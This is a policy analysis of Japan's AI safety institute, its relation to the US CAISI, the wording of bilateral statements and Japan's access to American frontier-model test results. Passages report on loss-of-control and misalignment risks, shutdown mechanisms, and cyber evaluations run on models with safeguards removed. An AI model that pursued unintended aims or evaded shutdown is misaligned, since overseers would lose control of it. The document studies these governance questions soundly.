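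| Social effects | In scope | In scope | No task |

The programmes overlap most on measurement, standards and security, though CAISI tests powerful models itself and J-AISI has mainly written guides. The October 2025 memorandum also covered sector-specific uses of AI, which J-AISI had been working on with industry since at least June.

Japan differs from the US more than the task list of the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) shows, because other Japanese institutes do much of the work on fairness, privacy and false information. J-AISI's *Introduction to AI safety initiatives on the J-AISI Partnership* (2025) lists 20 projects by its five partner organisations. Scientists at RIKEN built an AI system that teaches people to make less biased decisions. Several participants doubted the system was fair, but it still led people to reconsider their own criteria. RIKEN researchers have also studied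 how voice assistants collect personal information.

The National Institute of Informatics contributed a dataset of 1,800 questions and answers for training and testing Japanese language models. People wrote all of them and sorted the risks into 56 detailed categories, including frauds common in Japan, such as calls from someone pretending to be a relative in trouble. In one experiment, 12 AI systems answered 183 of the questions, and three experienced graders judged each answer. Another partner was developing a tool that checks a language model's claims against information on the web.

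J-AISI registered most of these projects in August and September 2024 and still listed them in September 2025, after CAISI had lost its task on AI-generated content. J-AISI's own JAI-Trust benchmarks also cover bias and false information. Japan therefore did not drop these subjects when the US did.

### Which decisions came first

| Date | Country | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Japan | Two ministries publish the AI Guidelines for Business |
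| June 2024 | Japan | The government adopts a strategy on both AI innovation and AI safety |
| Summer 2024 | Japan | An expert panel starts work on AI law |
| December 2024 | Japan | The panel submits its draft report |
| 6 January 2025 | Japan | J-AISI presents plans for an industry group and automated testing |
| 20 January 2025 | United States | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 4 February 2025 | Japan | The panel completes its report |
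| May 2025 | Japan | Parliament passes the AI Promotion Act |
| 3 June 2025 | United States | The US AISI becomes CAISI |
| 30 June 2025 | Japan | J-AISI presents its industry subgroups |
| 23 July 2025 | United States | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan |
| 28 October 2025 | Both | The two governments sign the memorandum |
| 23 December 2025 | Japan | The cabinet adopts the first AI Basic Plan |
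| 14 July 2026 | Japan | The cabinet adopts the second AI Basic Plan |

The expert panel behind the AI Promotion Act met seven times and heard from 15 researchers, companies and others, according to *AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ 概要*, a summary of its report. The panel recommended promoting innovation while dealing with risks, and combining existing laws with guidelines. It also recommended that the government set up a central body for AI policy, adopt a national strategy, and investigate and advise on risks.

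Officials were also drafting the bill before Trump took office. *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）の概要*, an outline from December 2024, lists the bill's principles: to keep Japan's ability to do its own AI research, make its industry more competitive, ensure that people develop and use AI transparently and properly, and help lead international cooperation. The final report of 4 February came two weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, which left little time for a change of direction.

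The government promulgated the Act on 4 June 2025, the day after Lutnick renamed the American institute, and the Act took full effect on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office. The June dates are close by coincidence, since parliament had passed the law in May. Article 16 allows the government to study harm caused by AI and give companies guidance and advice, but the Act did not allow it to fine companies that ignored the advice.

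### The case for American influence

The change in J-AISI's team descriptions is consistent with American influence. Between January and May 2025, the descriptions moved from bias and AI-generated content towards evaluation methods, conformity assessment and attacks on AI systems. Lutnick asked CAISI for similar work in June, but Japanese officials could see the direction of US policy before then. Trump had won the election in November 2024, so even the plans of 6 January 2025 could reflect some anticipation of his policies.

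The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) issued overviews dated 30 June and 1 August 2025. The Action Plan came out between them, so comparing them offers a closer test of its effect. The August overview recorded CAISI's new name and no longer gave the British and American institutes as examples of foreign partners, but J-AISI's teams, their tasks and its scope were unchanged. J-AISI may have removed the examples only because both institutes had new names. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office still used both old names in its description of J-AISI's duties.

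The case for American influence is stronger after the October 2025 memorandum. Japan's second AI Basic Plan lists CAISI first among the institutes with which Japan should exchange views on evaluation and standards, subjects that closely match those in the memorandum. J-AISI's planned tests for dangerous misuse also resemble CAISI's tests for national security risks, although Japanese officials took the British institute as their model.

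The US shift may also have made some Japanese choices easier without causing them. Ministers who wanted a law without penalties had less reason to worry that their closest ally would consider it too weak. The American emphasis on standards gave J-AISI a diplomatic reason to put more effort into work it was already doing. Official papers would rarely record this kind of influence, so its absence from them doesn't rule it out.

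### The case for causes at home

Japan's policy of pursuing innovation and safety together is clear in its June 2024 strategy, but it began earlier. According to Ichikawa's timeline of Japanese policy, the government adopted its principles of "human-centric" AI in March 2019 and published several sets of voluntary guidelines over the following years.

The government had economic reasons to promote AI. The Cabinet Office justified the Act by arguing that Japan was behind in developing and using AI and that many people were anxious about its risks. In *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ* (Tsuruoka, 2025), an economy ministry official pointed to Japan's "digital deficit", the gap between what it pays other countries for digital services and what it earns from them. The deficit was ¥6.7 trillion in 2024. Tsuruoka warned that it could grow if Japan relied entirely on foreign AI, but also saw AI as a chance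 to regain competitiveness.

These concerns help explain J-AISI's choice of subjects. Officials saw Japan's best opportunities in AI for particular industries and in "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. J-AISI's subgroups on healthcare and robotics fit these two areas. The Cabinet Office recorded a comment in its April 2026 paper that J-AISI had focused mainly on reducing businesses' worries about AI over the previous two years.

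The domestic explanation fits most of the evidence better. Japanese officials had set out the plan for an industry group, the automated testing tool and the main principles of the Act before 20 January 2025. Work on fairness and false information also continued, which would be unexpected if Japan were copying Washington. American influence is more plausible in the choice of topics for cooperation after the memorandum. The evidence on the teams' tasks in May 2025 is ambiguous because J-AISI never explained why it rewrote them.

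### The second AI Basic Plan

In its first AI Basic Plan, of December 2025, the government aimed to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. It promised to promote the use of AI, strengthen development in Japan, make AI more reliable, and adapt society to it. It assigned J-AISI to evaluate AI models, including their security and whether they are appropriate, which is a broader criterion than safety.

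Prime Minister Takaichi had asked for a fuller version by the following summer even before the cabinet adopted the first. The models released in spring 2026 therefore influenced the content of that year's revision but not its timing. The officials' April discussion paper covered cyberattacks mainly in the part on J-AISI. The draft followed on 19 June, with an English translation, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026). Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) that the draft stressed the growing risk of AI-aided cyberattacks, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind.

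On 10 July, the government's AI headquarters approved the text for the cabinet. According to *人工知能戦略本部* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Takaichi told the meeting that the government should be able to evaluate high-performance AI. She promised to review related rules, including the AI Promotion Act, and to strengthen J-AISI. She also wanted Japan to host an AI summit soon.

The passages on cyberattacks in the approved text, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画（案）* (2026), refer to "high-performance AI" without naming Claude Mythos. The government worried about agents that could find a weakness in a computer system, plan an attack, carry it out and correct their own mistakes. It wanted J-AISI to evaluate such models to help prevent threats to national security, and to collect information on weaknesses and incidents from abroad.

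Under a cybersecurity programme called Project YATA-Shield, the government planned to warn operators of critical infrastructure and to introduce measures in finance and other fields first, then elsewhere. It would also use high-performance AI to look for weaknesses in its own important systems. J-AISI's part is to evaluate AI models' cybersecurity abilities and gather information on them.

The cabinet adopted the plan on 14 July. In *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026), Jiji Press again linked the revision to Claude Mythos. This was a kind of American influence, but it came from a company's technology, not from the renaming of the US AISI or the Action Plan. A Japanese government worried about cyberattacks would have had to respond to such a model no matter who was US president.

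MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026) describes an open form of "AI sovereignty" that avoids relying on particular companies or countries. Officials wanted systems for government, defence and critical infrastructure that would keep working if a foreign supplier cut them off. American policy may have contributed to this concern about foreign dependence, but the plan does not single out the United States. The first plan had already called for Japan not to rely entirely on other countries.

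The second plan also kept the broader subjects. In it, the government promised to support technology for detecting AI-generated content, study AI's effects on jobs, and protect people's rights when public agencies use AI. CAISI's task list includes none of these.

### Towards binding duties

After the cabinet's decision, the government moved away from purely voluntary rules for the most capable models. A Cabinet Office working group began reviewing the AI Promotion Act on 28 October 2026. On 18 November it produced an outline that would require providers of high-performance AI to take safety measures and report serious harm, according to 春夏冬. The outline covers models that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive terrorism, and models that behave in unexpected and seriously disruptive ways.

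Under the proposal, a provider that neglected its safety measures could be penalized only after ignoring the government's requests or instructions. Foreign providers would have the same duties if enough people in Japan used their services. The working group also wanted to write a larger role for J-AISI into law.

The working group largely kept the approach of the original Act. It rejected regulating the development or use of AI as such, and wanted existing laws and guidelines to keep covering most risks. But it concluded that the voluntary system had limits, because some companies, which it did not name, had refused to cooperate with government investigations under Article 16.

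The working group cited laws in the European Union and California to support binding duties. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used at least 10²⁵ computing operations. California's threshold is 10²⁶, the same as the general threshold in Biden's order. The Japanese outline gives no numerical threshold.

The proposed reporting duty suggests that Japan was not following Washington, which had ended its own in January 2025. The Japanese duty would be narrower than Biden's, covering serious harm and information that the government requests rather than regular reports on training. The working group did cite an American law, but it was a state law.

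Companies disagreed about how much the government should regulate. Anthropic's Japanese branch told the working group that voluntary efforts were not enough and supported clear rules for developers of the most advanced models. It wanted several countries to accept the same evaluation and report. Google asked the government to avoid duties that apply before release and to limit reporting to cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, argued that rules that did not cover foreign services would disadvantage domestic companies.

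On 27 November officials presented an outline of the bill, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), a Jiji Press report. The bill would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks, a rule apparently aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic. The government still had to complete the bill and submit it to parliament. The working group's outline had not specified how severe the penalties would be, how capable a model must be for the law to apply, or how much further J-AISI's role would expand.

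## The words Japanese officials use with Washington and with others

The Cabinet Office's working group wanted the new duties to cover models that behave in unexpected and seriously disruptive ways. A year earlier, the Japanese government had signed a memorandum with Washington that called for "secure and trustworthy" AI but left out "safe". Japanese officials may have learned to avoid "safe" with Americans. If so, the word should still appear in what they say at home and in texts that the United States did not help write. Comparing these texts requires some Japanese, because English uses "secure" and "security" for several Japanese words with different meanings.

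### The Japanese terms

The word for "safety" in J-AISI's Japanese name is *sēfuti*, a loanword from English. The ordinary Japanese word for "safe" is *anzen*, and *anzensei* means safety as a property, for example of an AI model. J-AISI's notice about its agreement with OpenAI, *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026), uses *sēfuti* in the institute's name but *anzensei* in the term for the "AI safety evaluation" that the two sides will discuss.

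*Anzen hoshō*, literally "guaranteeing safety", means national security and covers armies, hostile states and supply chains. For technical protection, such as cybersecurity, officials mostly use another loanword, *sekyuriti*.

The Japanese government's usual phrase for the kind of AI it wants is *anzen, anshin de shinrai dekiru AI*. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs translates this as "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", as in its *1st Japan-France High-Level Dialogue on AI* (2026). *Shinrai dekiru* means "can be trusted". *Anshin*, translated as "secure", means peace of mind, but English readers are more likely to associate "secure" with protection from hackers.

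"Secure" or "security" in an English text may stand for *anshin*, *anzen hoshō* or *sekyuriti*. The Japanese–French statement on AI of April 2026, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan published in Japanese, contains all three. Its first part, headed as being on the *anzensei* ("safety") of AI, covers international governance and the risks of AI models. Its second, headed as being on AI for *anzen hoshō* ("security"), is mostly about trade, supply chains and research. Someone who saw only the English words might think the two parts were more closely related than they are.

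In the Japanese version of the 2025 memorandum, the Cabinet Office translated "secure and trustworthy" as *anshin de shinrai dekiru*, the usual phrase without *anzen* ("safe"). It could have used *sekyuriti* for "secure", as it did for "research security" on the next page. A Japanese reader therefore sees a promise of AI that people can use without worry, where an American official might see protection against theft and attack. A reader who knows the full Japanese phrase will also notice that *anzen* is missing. The two governments used "safe" in the memorandum to describe fusion energy, but not AI.

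The Cabinet Office's Japanese translation softened another word. The governments had agreed on "refocusing" the partnership between the institutes, and the White House used the same verb when it announced the deal. The translation uses *aratamete jūten o oku*, "to place emphasis anew", which could describe renewed attention to the same work. It also changes "advanced AI models" to "next-generation" models. The two governments signed only the English text, so the translation doesn't change what they agreed, but a Japanese reader of it would see less of a break with the past than an American reader of the original.

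### One institute, two partners

The memorandum and the statement with France are a good pair to compare in full because both mention J-AISI and both date from Prime Minister Takaichi's government. Both also have official Japanese versions, so the comparison does not rely on English wording.

With the United States, Japan wanted AI that is *anshin* (gives people peace of mind) and trustworthy. With France, it wanted AI that is also *anzen* (safe), and Takaichi and President Emmanuel Macron agreed that international governance should centre on all three qualities.

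The institutes also have different purposes in the two texts. J-AISI and CAISI are to promote AI innovation by fostering a trustworthy ecosystem. J-AISI and its French counterpart are to do more joint research on safety, security and evaluation "to reduce the risks" of developing and introducing AI. The memorandum does not contain the word "risk". Takaichi and Macron used it several times, including for the "security and safety risks" of AI models with a large influence on society's systems. They gave information manipulation and cybersecurity as examples.

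Innovation appears in both. Takaichi and Macron wanted to encourage it while reducing the associated risks, a combination Japan had favoured since at least 2024. The memorandum includes encouraging innovation but not reducing the risks.

The practical difference may be smaller than it looks, because J-AISI could describe the same test of a model's hacking skills to the French as research on risk and to the Americans as "improving understanding" of advanced models.

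The two texts also differ in ways unrelated to their audience. The one with France is a statement by two leaders on AI alone, which left room for a whole section on safety, while the one with the United States is a ministerial agreement that also covers medicines, quantum technology and space. The statement with France also came six months later, and France may have asked for some of the language.

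### What Japan signs and says elsewhere

Under Biden, the two governments had used the full phrase together. In a February 2024 text on their digital cooperation, the U.S. State Department (2024) said both countries would foster an environment for "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI systems". The Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 project that produced the 2023 code of conduct, would guide this work.

But their leaders used little safety language even then. In the April 2024 *United States-Japan Joint Leaders' Statement*, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, Biden and Prime Minister Kishida promised to advance the Hiroshima process and strengthen collaboration between the two safety institutes. The passage on AI uses the word "safety" only in the institutes' name. When Trump met Kishida's successor, Shigeru Ishiba, in February 2025, the two leaders presented AI as a technology in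 which their countries should lead the world.

AI safety had disappeared from the White House's account of US-Japan talks by the time Takaichi visited Washington in March 2026. The *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes AI as a tool for scientific discovery, to be developed with faster computers and quantum technology, and uses "security" to refer to energy, investment and the region. The White House wrote this document alone, so it shows what Washington chose to publicise, and Takaichi may have raised other matters.

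The governments also left the Hiroshima process out of the memorandum and the fact sheet, though they had named it in both 2024 texts. Japan had more reason to mind this than the loss of "safe", because the process was Japan's own diplomatic project.

Takaichi used the full phrase when she addressed a worldwide audience. In her video message to the summit in India, *AI Impact Summit, Video Message by Sanae Takaichi, Prime Minister of Japan* (2026), she presented a "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" ecosystem as essential to innovation and added that "the key to this is 'trustworthiness.'"

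The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October 2026, with the United States taking part. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the statement that France issued as chair, using the Japanese government's translation. The statement's title refers to the "security" of frontier models, but its content is broader. It describes two groups of risks. The first comes from cybersecurity problems and from unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, and the second comes from people misusing models for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including before release.

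Japan's internal affairs minister, Hisayuki Fujii, offered to cooperate on AI safety, including risk assessment, and spoke of building "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" with developing countries. He used the full phrase at a meeting the Americans took part in.

Japan's agreements without the United States contain the same language. In the July 2026 *Japan–India Joint Statement on cooperation in the field of artificial intelligence*, from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, the two prime ministers called for AI that is "safe, secure, trustworthy" and has five other qualities, the last being "innovation-oriented". They noted that frontier models could strengthen cyber defences but also help attackers. The EU and Japan promised an arrangement on AI research and innovation "as well as AI safety", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU and Japan accelerate cooperation on AI, data, quantum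 and chips*.

Takaichi sounded more like the memorandum when she spoke at home, in a speech that needed no American approval. Presenting the second AI Basic Plan to ministers on 10 July 2026, she said *shinrai dekiru AI* ("trustworthy AI") four times, according to the Prime Minister's Office. She never used *anzen*, the Japanese word for safety, and the English word "safety" came up only in J-AISI's name.

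The table compares these texts with the Paris declaration of 9 November 2026, which the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Each cell shows what the word refers to.

| Text | Safe, safety | Secure, security | Trustworthy | Innovation | Risk | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the US: leaders' statement, April 2024 | Institutes' name | Military and economic security | No | Technology in general | Not about AI | No |
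| With the US: memorandum, October 2025 | J-AISI's name; fusion energy | AI; research | AI | Purpose of the institutes' work | No | No |
| With the US: White House fact sheet, March 2026 | No | Energy, investment, the region | No | AI for science | Foreign investment | No |
| Mixed: Takaichi to the India summit, February 2026 | AI | AI; information | AI | Needs safe AI | AI, including information security | No |
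| Mixed: G7 chair's statement and Fujii's remarks, October 2026 | AI (Fujii) | Frontier models | AI (Fujii) | "Transformative" opportunities | Misuse; unintended behaviour | Yes |
| Without the US: Japan and France, April 2026 | AI; joint research | AI; national and economic security | AI; supply chains | Together with reducing risk | Influential AI models | No |
| Without the US: Japan and India, July 2026 | AI; children | AI; critical infrastructure | AI; supply chains | AI | Misuse of frontier models | No |
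| Without the US: Paris declaration, November 2026 | AI standards | AI design and use | "Trust" only | Together with protection | Misuse; autonomy; misalignment | Yes |
| At home: Takaichi to ministers, July 2026 | J-AISI's name | No | AI | Technological change | Cyberattacks | No |

Counting these words would be misleading. At the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, the leaders held a working lunch on the "safe, rapid and efficient" introduction of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The title includes "safe", but also "rapid". Both sides also have to agree on the wording of a joint text, and a phrase may be missing because one side objected, because another ministry drafted the text, or because nobody thought of it. A chair's statement is the chair's account of a meeting, so the American delegation at the G7 may not have accepted every word.

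Translation also makes the wording harder to interpret, because the Japanese word *anzen* can mean either "safe" or "secure". The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan published a Japanese version of a joint statement on the opportunities of AI, in which the signatories support growth-friendly regulation and AI exports, and want an ecosystem that is *anzen* and trustworthy. An English text with these priorities might use either word.

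### J-AISI's own vocabulary

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) kept "safety" in its name after the British and American institutes dropped the word. It still appeared in J-AISI's overview of 1 July 2026 and in the title of its yearly report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026).

The Japan AI Safety Institute changed how it describes its own origins. In August 2025 it wrote that Japan "too" had founded an institute after discussions in the Hiroshima process and at the AI Safety Summit, the British meeting at Bletchley Park. In the heading of its July 2026 overview, it credits only the Hiroshima process, though a footnote still links to the summit. This makes the institute look more like a Japanese initiative and less like a response to a British one. The change was probably not aimed at an American audience, since the overview is in Japanese and Washington had shown little enthusiasm for the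 G7's codes of conduct.

J-AISI and an economy ministry official also still referred to risk and safety after the memorandum. On 29 October 2025, the day after it was signed, J-AISI made an agreement with the American company Anthropic on methods for evaluating the "capabilities, limitations, and risks of AI models", according to J-AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025). The same day, the ministry official Tsuruoka gave a talk with both industrial competitiveness and AI *sēfuti* (safety) in its title.

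### Takaichi's speech and the Paris declaration

In February 2025, three weeks after Trump's inauguration, Japan signed the Paris summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. The signatories wanted AI to be safe, secure and trustworthy, among other things, but gave more attention to access, jobs and the environment. In April 2026 Takaichi and Macron reaffirmed their commitment to developing AI in line with the statement.

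The meeting that France hosted on 9 November 2026, which Takaichi joined online, was more directly about danger. Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) reports that she told the meeting that cutting-edge AI posed new security challenges, "such as its use in cyberattacks and loss of control". She argued that international cooperation is essential because the effects cross borders, and that governments should discuss how to help innovation and deal with risks at the same time.

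Takaichi's remark about loss of control was notable because four months earlier she had given her ministers only cyberattacks as an example of the new risks. Commerce Secretary Lutnick did not include loss of control in his examples when he renamed the American institute. It is unclear from Jiji's English report whether Takaichi used *anzen hoshō* or *sekyuriti* for "security". The first would make loss of control a matter of national security, like a foreign attack, while the second would make it closer to a technical fault.

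The meeting's declaration goes further than the speech. The signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially misuse and "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers promise to build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. All of them agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format, and they see a role for the Network in making results comparable.

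Sources disagree on whether Japan signed the final document. In *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, Ziegler (2026) reported on 11 November that Takaichi had called for more safety but had not signed. A day earlier, the Government of the Netherlands had listed Japan as a signatory, along with Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone.

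The Canadian page helps to explain the conflict. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists only six countries and omits Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone. But the Canadian government added that it was updating the text and that the declaration was still open to new endorsements. Its version also appears to be an earlier draft, since it calls for quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Dutch version and the French one, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add "verification".

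The most likely explanation is that Japan joined after the first list came out and that Ziegler relied on that list. Takaichi's absence from the room may also have caused confusion. Some doubt remains, because Jiji does not mention a signature and the Dutch list leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese company that the Canadians had listed. Still, Japan very probably signed, because a government's later and longer list of signatories is better evidence than a photo caption and a headline.

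Neither list includes the United States, though Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. Six days later, Japan signed the San Francisco Declaration on supply chains with the United States. Britain also signed both declarations. Joining a safety declaration without Washington did not stop either country from joining a security declaration with it.

The word "security" is not in itself evidence that Washington set Japanese officials' agenda. In French, the word can also cover safety. The November text is titled an *appel pour la sécurité*, which the French government translated as a call for "safety and security". 日本時事新聞's *日仏ICT政策協議、約1年11か月ぶりに東京で開催 AIセキュリティや量子技術を議論* (2026) reported that French officials had also discussed "AI security" with Japan's internal affairs ministry in Tokyo on 5 November, along with mobile networks, quantum technology and the protection of young people online.

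### Why the wording differs

Japan seems to have adapted its wording to its audience in the memorandum. Japan and the United States used the full phrase in February 2024 but dropped "safe" in October 2025, and Japan used the full phrase again with France six months later. The White House gave Japan's and South Korea's institutes the same job in the same words, so the omission probably came from the American side and Japan accepted it.

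This adaptation seems limited to texts that Washington has to sign. Fujii used "safe" at the G7 meeting, and J-AISI used it with OpenAI. Takaichi left out *anzen* in her July speech, but tact towards Americans is unlikely to be the reason, because she was talking to her own ministers. She apparently finds "trustworthy" a useful word for a policy that is mainly about getting people to use AI. A Japanese negotiator with the same view could have given up "safe" without considering it a great loss.

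Japan was already attached to the word "trustworthy" before the American turn, and it has put a good deal of work into the Hiroshima process, which is in effect known by the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". The process's "friends", governments that support its aims, numbered 70 by August 2026, counting the EU. In October, 31 organisations published reports on how they follow its code of conduct, up from 19 in the first round, although only seven in each round were Japanese. Japan would have had a lot to lose by dropping the phrase everywhere to please one government, even its closest ally.

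The phrase "loss of control" appears in the table only in October and November 2026, so continuity cannot explain it. Its use looks more like a real change of view, which moved Japan closer to the concerns in Biden's 2023 order. Takaichi may again have been adapting to her audience, this time a French one, since France chaired the G7 meeting and hosted the one in Paris. But Japanese officials then included a similar danger in the working group's outline of 18 November, whose audience was the Japanese parliament and the companies that would have to comply.

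## Japan's access to American findings on frontier models

To enforce a law on models that behave disruptively, the Japanese government needs to know which models do so. The most capable models are American, and CAISI tests many of them before release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Japan could benefit from this work only if someone shared the results with it, and during 2026 the US government cut off much of the access that outsiders had had.

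### From the developer to Tokyo

A developer first decides whether to give the American centre a model. The centre's staff test it, sometimes with specialists from other agencies, and give the findings to the developer, which can correct a weakness before release. Other parts of the US government may see the findings too. The government then decides whether to inform an ally and whether to publish a report.

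The results of the 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 reached the public this way, in a report. Britain, as co-tester, knew them before the release, but a Japanese official with no other source had to wait for the report.

In late 2025 CAISI was still publishing, mostly about Chinese models. That November it evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and found that it was the most capable Chinese model when it was released, though behind the leading American ones. The evaluation could help a Japanese company choose a model, but it revealed little about what American developers would release next.

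The table shows what a Japanese official could learn at each stage.

| Stage | 2024 | Late 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer gives the centre a model | That Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements | The same | That five developers have agreements |
| The centre tests it | Methods, from published reports | Methods, from published reports | Methods, from draft guidance; cyber benchmarks under the June order are classified |
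| The developer receives the findings | Nothing recorded; J-AISI has no known agreement with a developer | Whatever Anthropic agrees to share | Whatever Anthropic and OpenAI agree to share |
| Other US agencies see them | Nothing public | Nothing public | Nothing public |
| Allies receive them | No recorded sharing with Japan; Britain helps run tests | No recorded sharing; the October memorandum promises better "understanding" of advanced models | The same; Britain still runs some tests with the centre |
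| The public reads a report | Results for o1 | Results for Chinese models, compared with American ones | A joint British-American report on one Chinese model in July; regular reports have stopped |

Japan's clearest loss is in the last row. Japan had no known access to confidential American results in 2024, so the US government had little to take away at the earlier stages.

### The May 2026 agreements

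On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk reported that the centre had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

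Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. A model with its safeguards on may refuse to write a program for breaking into a computer, in which case the tester learns only about the safeguards. With the safeguards removed, the tester can measure what a criminal who got round them could do with the model. These results are valuable to a country preparing its defences, but they are also the results a government would be most reluctant to share.

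The agreements allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on national security risks that the centre has led since November 2024. NIST's announcement mentions information-sharing and a clear understanding of AI "in government", but no foreign partner. By contrast, when the US AISI announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, it said it would work with the British institute.

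Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the description of the new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The agreements apparently continued.

### The order of 2 June

Four weeks after the announcement, President Trump gave the most sensitive work to other agencies. His Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, is only consulted.

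The same agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether a model it was building was "covered", and then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. Trump added that this part of the order did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

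The order has no provision on allies, but it does not restrict trusted partners to Americans, so a Japanese bank or power company could become one if both the developer and the US government agreed. However, Trump's examples of critical infrastructure operators were rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, so he was probably thinking of American organisations. The agencies can choose to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order does not assign this work to the State Department, which would normally deal with Japan.

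Japan could still benefit indirectly. Trump also ordered the creation of a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies would look for software flaws and coordinate the release of patches. If they find a flaw in a program used worldwide and its maker releases a patch, Japanese users can install it too. But they may have less time to prepare than an American company that took part in the search.

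### The end of published evaluations

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story and names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of these officials. The officials were worried that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to continue testing and working with other agencies.

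The halt was only partial. On 23 July the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about Moonshot AI's latest model. In one test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models reached 28.5 steps on average. In a second test, on 41 weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, these American models took full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

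The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so their report on a Chinese model also gave Japanese readers useful information about American ones. It showed that the best models came close to completing an attack on a small, poorly defended network. But the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the scores are a weaker guide to how the models would perform against well-protected networks.

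CAISI also narrowed what it published about Chinese models. In an August letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, cited reports that CAISI's latest evaluations no longer covered propaganda and censorship. The Action Plan had specifically asked for research on both, to be published "as appropriate".

ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research by November, but this seems to apply more to test results than to methods. NIST is inviting public comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from AI. J-AISI can learn from the draft how Americans would test whether a model helps an amateur make a weapon, but not how any particular model performed.

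The White House finalised the framework for developers in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether it allows trusted partners to be foreign or allows the agencies to share their findings with an allied government.

### CAISSI and the White House

The centre got its third name, CAISSI, between mid-August 2026, when NIST still called it CAISI, and 12 October, when a Reuters report used the new name. The change most likely came around the end of September. IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reported on 30 September that the president would officially rename artificial intelligence, and NIST's general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), was last edited the same day.

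The centre's role hardly changed with its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research on "SI". Lutnick had described it the same way in June 2025, but with AI as the subject.

The change in supervision matters more. The administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information. There they would report to Cairncross and to Kratsios, who had signed the 2025 memorandum in Tokyo. A Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier, around April. The plan fits what two former officials told the Associated Press in November, that staff had been asked to report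 informally to the White House. CAISSI remained part of the Commerce Department.

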